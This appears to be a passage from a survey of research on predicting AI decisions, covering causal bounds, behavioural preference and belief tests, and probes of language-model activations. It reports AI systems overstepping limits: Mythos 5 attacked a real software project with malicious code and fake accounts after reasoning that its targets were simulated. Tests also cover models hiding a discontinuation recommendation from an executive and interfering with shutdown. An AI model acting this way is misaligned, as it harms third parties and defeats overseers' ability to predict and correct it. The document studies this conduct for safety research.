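E(Y | z, d) × P(z | d) − [E(Y | z, d*) × P(z | d*) + 1 − P(z | d*)] > 0

Here z is the value that the new situation fixes, such as a blood pressure of 1, and P(z | d) is how often that value occurred in training under decision d. Y is the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and E(Y | z, d) is its average in those cases. The full theorem adjusts both parts of the formula for anything else the AI can see.

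In training, 40% of patients had a blood pressure of 1. All of them recovered with treatment 1 and half recovered with treatment 0. The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore

1 × 0.4 − (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

and the lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 0 is

0.5 × 0.4 − (1 × 0.4 + 0.6) = 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Model B is an example of the worst case for treatment 1, with a recovery rate of 40% under treatment 1 and 80% under treatment 0.

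The observations do carry some information, because without them the gap could be as low as −1. They would carry more if the new situation had been common in training. If 90% of the training patients had had a blood pressure of 1, with the same recovery rates among them, the lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 would have been 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35, and the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. With these recovery rates, the observer could have done so if more than two thirds of the training patients had had a blood pressure of 1.

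### When the observer knows less

Real systems are unlikely to have perfectly accurate beliefs or to pursue exactly the objective the observer has in mind. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the lowest possible gaps under several weaker assumptions.

| What the observer knows | Lowest gap favouring treatment 1 | Lowest gap favouring treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact beliefs, known objective, blood pressure fixed at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
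| The same, but the AI's beliefs are only approximately right | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues a proxy for recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Exact beliefs, known objective, but only the new proportion of patients with blood pressure 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Exact beliefs, known objective, but only that something about blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the probability the AI assigns to any event in training may be wrong by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues estimated these gaps by sampling many sets of beliefs within that limit. Applying the limit to each treatment separately and calculating the worst case directly gives slightly lower gaps of −0.6 and −0.9.

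In the third row, the AI measures success by a proxy for recovery. The observer knows only that when a patient recovers, the proxy also records a success at least 90% of the time. Raising this to 100% would improve the gaps only to −0.6 and −0.8, because the observer still wouldn't know how the proxy scores patients who don't recover. It might count all the failures of treatment 0 as successes. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, both gaps fall to −1.

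In the fourth row, the patients are older than in training, and 90% of them have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% in training. The observer and the AI know the new proportion but not what caused the change. The gaps are for patients with a blood pressure of 1. The method may understate how predictable the AI is.

In the last row, the AI learns that blood pressure works differently in the new environment, but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can never rule out any decision after such an unspecified change, whatever the training data. For example, every patient might now have the opposite blood pressure from the one they would have had in training. Nobody has seen how any patient responds in that condition, so the AI could believe that treatment 1 always fails and treatment 0 always works, or the reverse.

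An AI that doesn't always choose the best action is also harder to predict. If it can't distinguish between decisions whose expected utilities are very close, the observer can't rule anything out unless the lowest gap exceeds some positive margin.

Some of the AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the training environment. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's behaviour is always compatible with the belief that a patient would have fared no differently as a member of another group. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI intends to be unfair in this sense.

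### What narrows the range

Observing the AI in more environments can help predict what it will do in a new one. Suppose the new situation fixes both blood pressure and diet, and the AI has already worked in a clinic where a drug fixed blood pressure alone. If it was grounded there too, its world model has to fit the results from that clinic, which excludes some possibilities. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding an environment never reduces the lowest possible gap, and may raise it enough to rule out a decision.

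Knowledge of causes can also help the observer predict the AI's choice. In the medical example, hidden differences between types of patient affect both blood pressure and recovery. Suppose instead that doctors knew that nothing hidden affected both, and that the AI's world model reflected this. Then the patients who had a blood pressure of 1 in training would show how everyone would respond to the drug. The AI would expect treatment 1 to work for all patients and treatment 0 for half, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues study a weaker assumption, that there are no such hidden causes among patients who share some observed characteristic. This tightens the bounds but doesn't always determine which treatment the AI will choose, because the second drug may change how many patients have that characteristic.

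Seeing enough of an agent's behaviour would reveal its world model. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt about an agent with a known utility that adapts almost perfectly to every local change in its environment. For almost all environments of the kind they consider, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility, and an exact one if the agent adapts perfectly. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can achieve many different goals. The model recoverable from such an agent's policy is more accurate if the agent succeeds more often or can handle longer sequences of goals.

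These results don't solve the hospital's problem, because to apply the first theorem to the medical AI, we would need to know what it prescribes when blood pressure is fixed at 1, which is what we were trying to predict. Competence also matters, because when an agent doesn't perform well enough on the relevant goals, we can construct a false model of its environment that still makes sense of its policy, as *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows.

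### What the bounds leave out

The bounds cover every world model that fits the data, however strange, without weighting them by likelihood. A lowest gap of −0.4 therefore doesn't mean that the AI will probably switch treatments. Bellot and colleagues contrast their approach with work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who assign probabilities to different theories of the environment and use them to calculate the probability of harm. This could give the hospital a more useful forecast, but because the training data fit models A and B equally well, it would depend on the probabilities assigned to them before seeing any data.

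The theorems also assume unlimited data, in which the AI has tried every decision in every kind of case. A system that has already settled on treatment 1 wouldn't produce such data. The causal models can't contain loops, so the bounds may be unreliable where feedback is important, for instance if the AI's prescriptions affect which patients come to the hospital later. The theorems don't cover an AI that follows rules regardless of expected utility, such as never choosing a harmful treatment. An observer who knew of such a rule might rule out a decision that the bounds leave open.

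Finally, the theorems don't use anything the AI says. The hospital could describe the second drug to a language model and ask which treatment it would prescribe. But as Bellot and colleagues point out, its answer may not match what it later does.

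## Behavioural tests on language models

Researchers now test language models on a large scale by inferring a preference or belief from a model's answers in one setting, using it to predict what the model will do in another, and counting how often the predictions are right. A hospital can run a similar check by asking a model which treatment it would prescribe and comparing the answer with what the model later does. So far, inferred beliefs have predicted behaviour better than inferred preferences, though mostly in short decision problems with clearly stated payoffs.

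### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, including GPT-4o, and asked each model which it would prefer, telling it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

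They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Their method gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², and predicts that

P(model picks x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the parrot's average utility is 1 higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the parrot 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it should do so only 69% of the time. The soft-optimal rule uses a single β for every choice, whereas this method lets a model be firm about some outcomes and hesitant about others.

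A set of utilities predicted the choices that the researchers had held back more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results. They also tended to value a situation by its likely consequences, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers gave the situations unrealistic consequences.

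Some of the preferences were disturbing. To compare quantities of different things, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose the utility of N lives is a ln(N) + b, where a is 1 for both Japanese and American lives and b is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives. Because ln(10) is about 2.3, one Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives. "Utility Engineering" reports roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o and adds that the model may deny having any such preference if asked directly.

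To test whether these utilities guide what models do, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities carry over to free text, but the model only had to say which outcome it prefers, without doing anything to bring it about.

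### Writing for a reward

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities to each model's choices in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and enacting various policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. According to the forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, most of these rankings were sensible, such as elephants above cockroaches, but the rankings also reproduced some of the disturbing preferences found in earlier work.

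Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which version was better without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers collected 8,400 such comparisons and ran similar ones with other changes to the prompt.

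| Version tested | Compared with | How often the first version won |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the model prefers | Reward it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful reward | No reward | 40.5% |

The preferred reward made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal for effort helped in 25 of them. The appeal also lengthened the failure reports by about 66 words on average, compared with less than two words for the preferred reward.

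Zhou and Ackerman checked whether they had missed a real effect. The models were able to write better, since they did so when the prompt appealed for effort. A larger gap in utility between the two rewards did not produce a larger gap in quality. Letting the models reason before writing did not help either. The models also wrote no better for high-ranked rewards, including saving 1,000 people, than when the prompt described a competition with no reward. This comparison matters because most of the low-ranked rewards also involved saving lives, and a writer who cared about lives at all might do their best for both.

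An agent that wanted to save those people would write better only if it thought that winning would save them, and a model may treat the sponsor as fictional. Models did not simply ignore the sentence about the sponsor, since their work got worse when it mentioned a harmful cause. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so a model might react to the mention of a harmful cause without expecting its essay to affect the world. A stronger test would use rewards that the model had good reason to consider real.

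Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities don't work as desires that motivate the models, and that an alarming ranking is therefore not necessarily a safety concern. They did not test the most capable models, and they say that goal-like behaviour could still appear in other settings.

A model's preferences may help predict the advice it gives. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) used models' preferences among entities to predict several kinds of behaviour, without instructing the models to act on those preferences. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the preferences predicted which donations the models recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well the models performed tasks. An observer who knew a model's favourite charity could therefore partly predict what it would tell a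 donor, but not how carefully it would check the charity's accounts.

### When "it depends" is an option

The preferences that researchers find also depend on which answers they allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Claude, to compare 16 values in the abstract, such as privacy and truthfulness. They then gave each model 3,000 dilemmas in which each course of action favoured different values, and correlated the ranking it had stated with the one its choices implied. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

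When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation varied widely, and for Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2. The researchers then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the ranking. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7, and most other models' correlations also rose. A model with no firm view on creativity versus adaptability will answer more or less arbitrarily if it has to choose, and enough of these answers can distort a ranking.

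Allowing the same neutral answers in the dilemmas had the opposite effect, as many models then avoided taking sides so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. This does not show that they acted against their stated values, because too few choices remained to support a ranking. But it does limit what an observer can infer from the 0.7 correlation, which describes models that have to choose. In ordinary use, a model can often ask a question, give both sides or decline.

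Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less well, and consistently did so for the Claude models. Andy Liu and colleagues had earlier found that such instructions improved the match by about 23% with a set of three values but only about 4% with a set of six, so 16 values may be too many for a model to apply at once.

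### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, applied the interpretationist's test to beliefs, by checking whether attributing one to a model helps to predict what it does. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, three sizes of Gemma 3, and two versions of GPT-5.6 called Luna and Terra. Each model considered 500 cases in each of three areas:

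- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease;
- whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is secretly the werewolf;
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

The researchers gave the model 16 separate prompts for each case. In three, they asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a verbal scale or within a range. In one, they asked for a plain decision, such as whether to test the patient. In the other 12, they asked for decisions under stated rules, in matching sets of three. In one set, they told the model to act if the probability was above 20%, offered it a bet that wins four points if the event occurs and loses one if it doesn't, or told it to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who maximises expected points would act above 20% in all three.

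Smolin and Wilder suppose that one hidden number, z, lies behind all 16 answers. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief that the event is true. If τ is the threshold in the prompt, then their rule for decisions can take the form

log(P(act) / P(not act)) = α + β × [log(z / (1 − z)) − log(τ / (1 − τ))]

Here α allows for a general bias towards acting or not acting, and β, much as in the soft-optimal rule, sets how sharply the model responds. With α = 0 and a threshold of 20%, the rule predicts these chances of acting:

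| Degree of belief | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 63% | 75% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 99.9% |

If the rule could take any form, every model would fit it, because a single number with enough decimal places could encode any 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore require that a stronger belief always makes the matching action more likely. Relaxing this requirement, or adding a second hidden number, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

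To test the idea, the researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The weaker models were much harder to predict. For the best models, the rule also worked for a type of prompt or a subject area that the researchers had left out when fitting it. Someone who had seen a strong model's decisions about werewolves and survey experiments could predict its decisions about kidney tests fairly well if they also knew some of its other answers about the same patient.

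For the best models, the probability they gave when asked captured more than 90% of the predictive value of all their other answers combined. The strongest models also began to act at a probability close to the threshold in the prompt. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision without a bet, so an observer would need to know how the question was worded as well as what the model believed.

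### Why beliefs may transfer more easily

Smolin and Wilder's prompts mostly told the models what to aim for. If a model is told that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, an observer already knows the objective and needs to infer only the belief. Zhou and Ackerman's models had to supply their own motive, but they responded when the prompt gave them one by asking for more effort. We would expect both results from systems that mainly follow instructions and have beliefs about the world but only weak aims of their own.

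The two experiments also involved different kinds of transfer. Smolin and Wilder used short answers about a patient to predict other short answers about the same patient. Zhou and Ackerman used choices between outcomes to predict the quality of an essay. When Zhou and Ackerman used preferences to predict other choices instead, 94.4% of the predictions were correct. Preferences might therefore carry over to new decisions but not to effort, which would also fit Slama and colleagues' findings on donations and task performance.

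But preferences can fail to carry over even from one kind of decision to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences inferred from standard one-off questions in behavioural economics with those inferred from strategic games. Models gave more weight to their partner's payoff in the questions than in the games, and every model appeared to care a great deal about the environment in the questions but substantially less in the games. Dissimilarity between tasks is therefore unlikely to fully explain why preferences fail to carry over.

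Beliefs also differ from preferences in that they can be checked against facts. All 16 of Smolin and Wilder's prompts concerned the same patient, with the same medical details, and developers train models to judge such evidence accurately. Little in training requires a model to rank nationalities the same way in a quiz and a game, or requires that ranking to affect how it translates a paragraph. This would help explain why more capable models had more coherent beliefs. It doesn't explain why they also had more coherent preferences in Mazeika and colleagues' tests, unless those preferences reflect what the models have learned about how people value things.

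An observer can also use a model's beliefs to work out its preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and its decisions, then find the weights on each kind of error that best fit both. For example, if a model orders a kidney test whenever it puts the chance of disease above 10%, it is acting as if a missed case were nine times as bad as an unnecessary test. These weights may predict the model's decisions better than a list of outcomes it says it likes, because they come from the same kind of decision.

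### Twelve changes to a situation

A model pursuing a goal should respond to some changes in its situation and not to others. For example, a model whose goal is to avoid replacement should act differently when someone threatens to replace it, but not when only the date in the prompt changes. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to study when models take actions that people would not approve of. Its 11 test environments included an assistant that could hide from the chief executive a message recommending that the assistant be discontinued, and a spam filter that could wrongly discard a security alert about AI.

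The researchers varied 12 features of these environments independently. They called six of them strategic, because they affect how useful the forbidden action would be to an agent with a goal:

- whether the instructions give the model a goal;
- whether that goal conflicts with what people want;
- whether the model is under threat;
- whether people will review its actions;
- whether the forbidden action would work;
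- whether its reasoning is private.

The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, encouragement to act independently, the amount of irrelevant text, and the date.

The researchers used more than 600,000 samples from 23 models to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of a forbidden action. They preferred odds to percentages because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%. A feature that doubles the odds raises a 1% rate to about 2%, a 33% rate to about 50%, and a 96% rate to about 98%.

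The strategic and non-strategic features explained the models' behaviour about equally well, and this did not change in more capable models. The largest effects came from having a goal, having a goal that conflicted with people's, instructions against misbehaving, and instructions about independence. More capable models seemed more sensitive to conflicts between goals, though individual models differed a lot.

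An observer who predicted these models' behaviour only from what would serve their goals would therefore miss about half of what mattered. But a "non-strategic" factor can still be relevant to some goals. For example, a model that aimed to follow instructions would also respond to being told not to misbehave. The result counts most clearly against assuming that the models pursue only the goal the scenario suggests.

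Changing one feature at a time can also separate explanations that fit the same behaviour. Suppose a new model interferes with its own shutdown less often than an old one. Its objective may give less weight to survival, or it may be less inclined to interfere with any process that people have set up. To find out which, an experimenter can test whether the new model interferes more often when doing so would prevent the shutdown than when it would not. If it does, that is evidence that its objective still gives some weight to survival.

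These actions were rare, and the researchers typically saw none in early versions of the tests. They had to redesign the environments to produce some, which can be misleading. If someone adjusts a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, the model will probably misbehave less in almost any other version, including one without the threat. To reduce this problem, the researchers judged each adjustment on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

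### A model that knew better

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), the attack did no real-world harm. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated.

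This suggests a simple explanation, which is that the model would not attack real people but mistakenly thought these people were not real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, a model's software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it whether an attack would be allowed and whom it would harm.

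After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet with all 16, it attacked in every replay the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. An observer who had asked the model for its opinion and assumed that it wanted to avoid harming people would have confidently predicted that it would not attack.

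Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Of the seven models in this experiment, only Opus 5.5 did not. But the size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

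The models may have believed that the attack was harmful but given more weight to finishing the task, or their belief may have changed while they worked. There is some evidence for the second explanation. The further Mythos 5 had got with the task, the more likely it was to call the maintainer simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. It argued, for instance, that a file of instructions for AI coding assistants showed that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. Every argument the researchers classed as clearly invalid favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. If so, the model's goal shaped the belief that was supposed to help predict its actions.

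The researchers then built 100 other simulated hacking tests to see how common the behaviour was. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
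| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 behaved alike by this measure, but their reasons support different predictions. If an attack became easier, we should be more worried about GPT-5.5, which held back mostly because it did not expect an attack to work.

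Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fake in 89% of its runs, which makes its 32% figure hard to apply to real work.

Smolin and Wilder's models answered each question separately, with the case provided. Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task after working for a long time and failing at other approaches. A belief elicited by a direct question may predict the model's answer to the next direct question well, but poorly predict what the model does fifty steps into a task.

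### The model, one conversation or a character

Mythos 5 gave one verdict when asked a question but acted on another during the task, and it is not obvious that any single thing held both views. Philosophers have proposed several candidates for what has the beliefs and goals. One is the *model*, the trained network that all its users share. Another is an *instance*, the model together with the text of one conversation. A third is a *persona*, a character that the model adopts and that may appear in many conversations.

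If each instance of a model has its own beliefs, what we learn about a belief in one conversation may not carry over to the next, as with desires. If a persona has the belief, we need to know which persona the model is playing.

Smolin and Wilder devised a way to measure how much of a belief belongs to the model and how much to the instance. They asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about each case without settling on a number. They sampled five passages of reasoning per case, then continued from each passage five times and asked for a probability. This gave 25 answers for each model and case, in five groups that each shared a line of reasoning.

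They then calculated how much of the variation in a model's answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning:

share = variance between lines of reasoning / total variance

Suppose the averages for the five lines have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and answers that follow the same line also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The share is then 10² / (10² + 10²) = 0.5, which is about what Smolin and Wilder typically found. So two instances of a model that have read the same medical record can form noticeably different beliefs about the patient only because their reasoning diverged by chance.

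The model still mattered, because answers from one line of reasoning helped to predict decisions that followed another. But answers from the same line usually predicted them better, and sometimes much better. An observer who wants to know what a running agent will do should therefore ask that agent, or a copy that has its full transcript, rather than start a fresh conversation with the same model. Asking a copy did not work for Mythos 5, even though its questioned and attacking copies started from the same edited summary.

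The branching test covers only beliefs, but the other experiments give some hints about goals. Mazeika and colleagues combined answers from many separate conversations, so the coherent preferences they found must come from something those conversations share, most likely the model. Yet these preferences had no measurable effect on how well Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did have an effect, and in essays the "world-class" version won 74.4% of the time. The new wording may have given the model a different character to play, or just told it what standard of work the user expected. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could give two characters opposite preferences and the same standard to meet, then check whether each works harder for the reward it is supposed to want.

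## Evidence from inside language models

The tests on Mythos 5 used only what the model wrote and did. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model while it works, which might reveal its beliefs and objective even when its actions don't. An observer who could read both accurately might be able to predict what the model will do. Researchers have tried something close to this in two studies of a small model in mazes, but the results so far are disappointing.

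### What a probe can tell us

For every token a language model processes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from those numbers. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes how researchers might look for a representation of truth. They would give the model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", record the activations from one layer, and train a probe on only those activations and the labels "true" and "false". If the probe labels new sentences correctly, the activations contain something that tends to accompany truth.

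A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect what experts widely believe, since the two usually coincide. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives a similar example from grammar, where a probe for grammatical categories may be relying on which word the model has just read.

A model may also contain information that it doesn't use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe trained on a model's final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of trials where the model had chosen the wrong one from about 50 candidates. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but altering those activations no longer affected the model's answer. The reverse was true in the middle layers, where altering the activations changed the answer even though probes could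 read little about the count there.

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes such a test on a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations which tiles were on which squares. When researchers changed the activations for a black tile on one square into those for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is much stronger evidence than the probes' accuracy alone that the network keeps track of the board.

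### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues combined probes with behavioural tests on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a text map showing the walls, its position and a goal, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. It chose a best move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids, but 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids and 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes.

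The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. An observer who knew how well it did on one set of grids could therefore expect similar results on rotated copies. But because this comparison is between averages, it could miss a slight habit of going right if the habit helped in some grids and hurt about as much in others.

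In other grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, which it did in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They also built a grid with two equally short routes and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time. Both routes served the stated goal equally well, so an observer who knew only that goal could not have predicted the preference. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

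### Maps and plans

The researchers next trained probes on activations from just before the model began to reason, to predict whether each square of the grid held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. On 11-by-11 grids, the best probe classified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a simpler, linear probe. The best probe's predicted positions for the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids, but it was worse at finding walls.

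If the model acts on a faulty map, its mistakes should be reasonable moves on that map. Arghal and colleagues tested this by working out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were best moves on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid and don't show that it lacks a goal.

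Yet about 87% of the model's moves were best moves in the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded maps, so an observer would have predicted the next move better from the real grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right in the real grid, depending on its size. This would be unlikely if the model were acting on the map exactly as decoded, so the probe probably introduced some of the map's errors.

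Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of runs, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. After reasoning, the probe did better on the first few moves but worse on longer sequences, perhaps because reasoning focuses the model on its next step. The activations evidently contain some information about the route, but not enough to predict most of it.

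### Splitting a mistake in two

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* whether the same model chooses the right move given what it seems to believe and value. They recorded 200 runs, totalling 3,194 decisions, in a 9-by-9 grid with a key, a door and a goal. They also made the model answer each prompt immediately, to compare its choices with and without reasoning.

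The researchers used probes to read the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They combined these readings into a probability for each of the 142 possible states and treated those probabilities as the model's belief. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much the model valued each state, looking for the values that would best predict its choices if it followed the soft-optimal rule and considered only the state each move leads to.

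With both estimates, they could calculate how much value the model lost by its choice, and why. Suppose the decoded belief assigns probability 0.7 to square A and 0.3 to square B, and the inferred values are as follows.

| Move | Value if at A | Value if at B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Down | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the model moves right, it can expect a value of 3. Given its belief, it should have gone up, for an expected 7. If it had known which square it was on, it could have chosen a move worth 10 in either case. So

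belief-action gap = 7 − 3 = 4

value of information = 10 − 7 = 3

total regret = 4 + 3 = 7

The belief-action gap is zero whenever the model makes the best move according to its decoded beliefs and inferred values, even if those beliefs are wrong. The value of information is what the model could gain by learning its true state before choosing.

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
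|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs and inferred values better, although the decoded beliefs were less sharp. In states excluded from the probes' training, the probe's best guess was within one square of the model's true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning, but only 60.8% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not make the model's choices more consistent simply by giving it a more precise estimate of its situation.

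The inferred values were much less successful at predicting the model's moves. In states not used in the fit, they predicted 29.2% of them before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards. Random guessing among the four moves would get 25%.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move, to see how its decision formed. The probability it gave to its eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. On average, its most probable move changed six times before settling, typically about halfway through.

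They then tested what could change the choice. In one experiment, they gave the model the grid from one decision and the beginning of its reasoning from another, in which it had made a different move. The model gave that other move a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made in this grid only 13% to 17%. This happened even when they used just the first tenth of the reasoning.

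Adding one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct made the model switch to it in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time. A similar sentence that named no move changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

Editing the activations worked much less well. The researchers edited those of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, where they could read fairly accurately how settled the decision was. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all of these tokens' activations at one layer with those from another decision produced the intended move 20.8% of the time.

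Arghal and colleagues had found something similar. They copied in activations from a run where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers at once did. This suggests that the information is spread across layers, so a small edit leaves most of it in place, but an added sentence becomes part of the text that every layer processes.

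The model may still use the information the probes detected, even though the edits failed. Okcu and colleagues point out that they tried only certain layers and kinds of edit, and had no edit known to work on this model for comparison. Also, their probes measured how settled the model's choice was, while their edits were meant to change which move it chose, and these may depend on different information.

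### Does the model ignore its beliefs?

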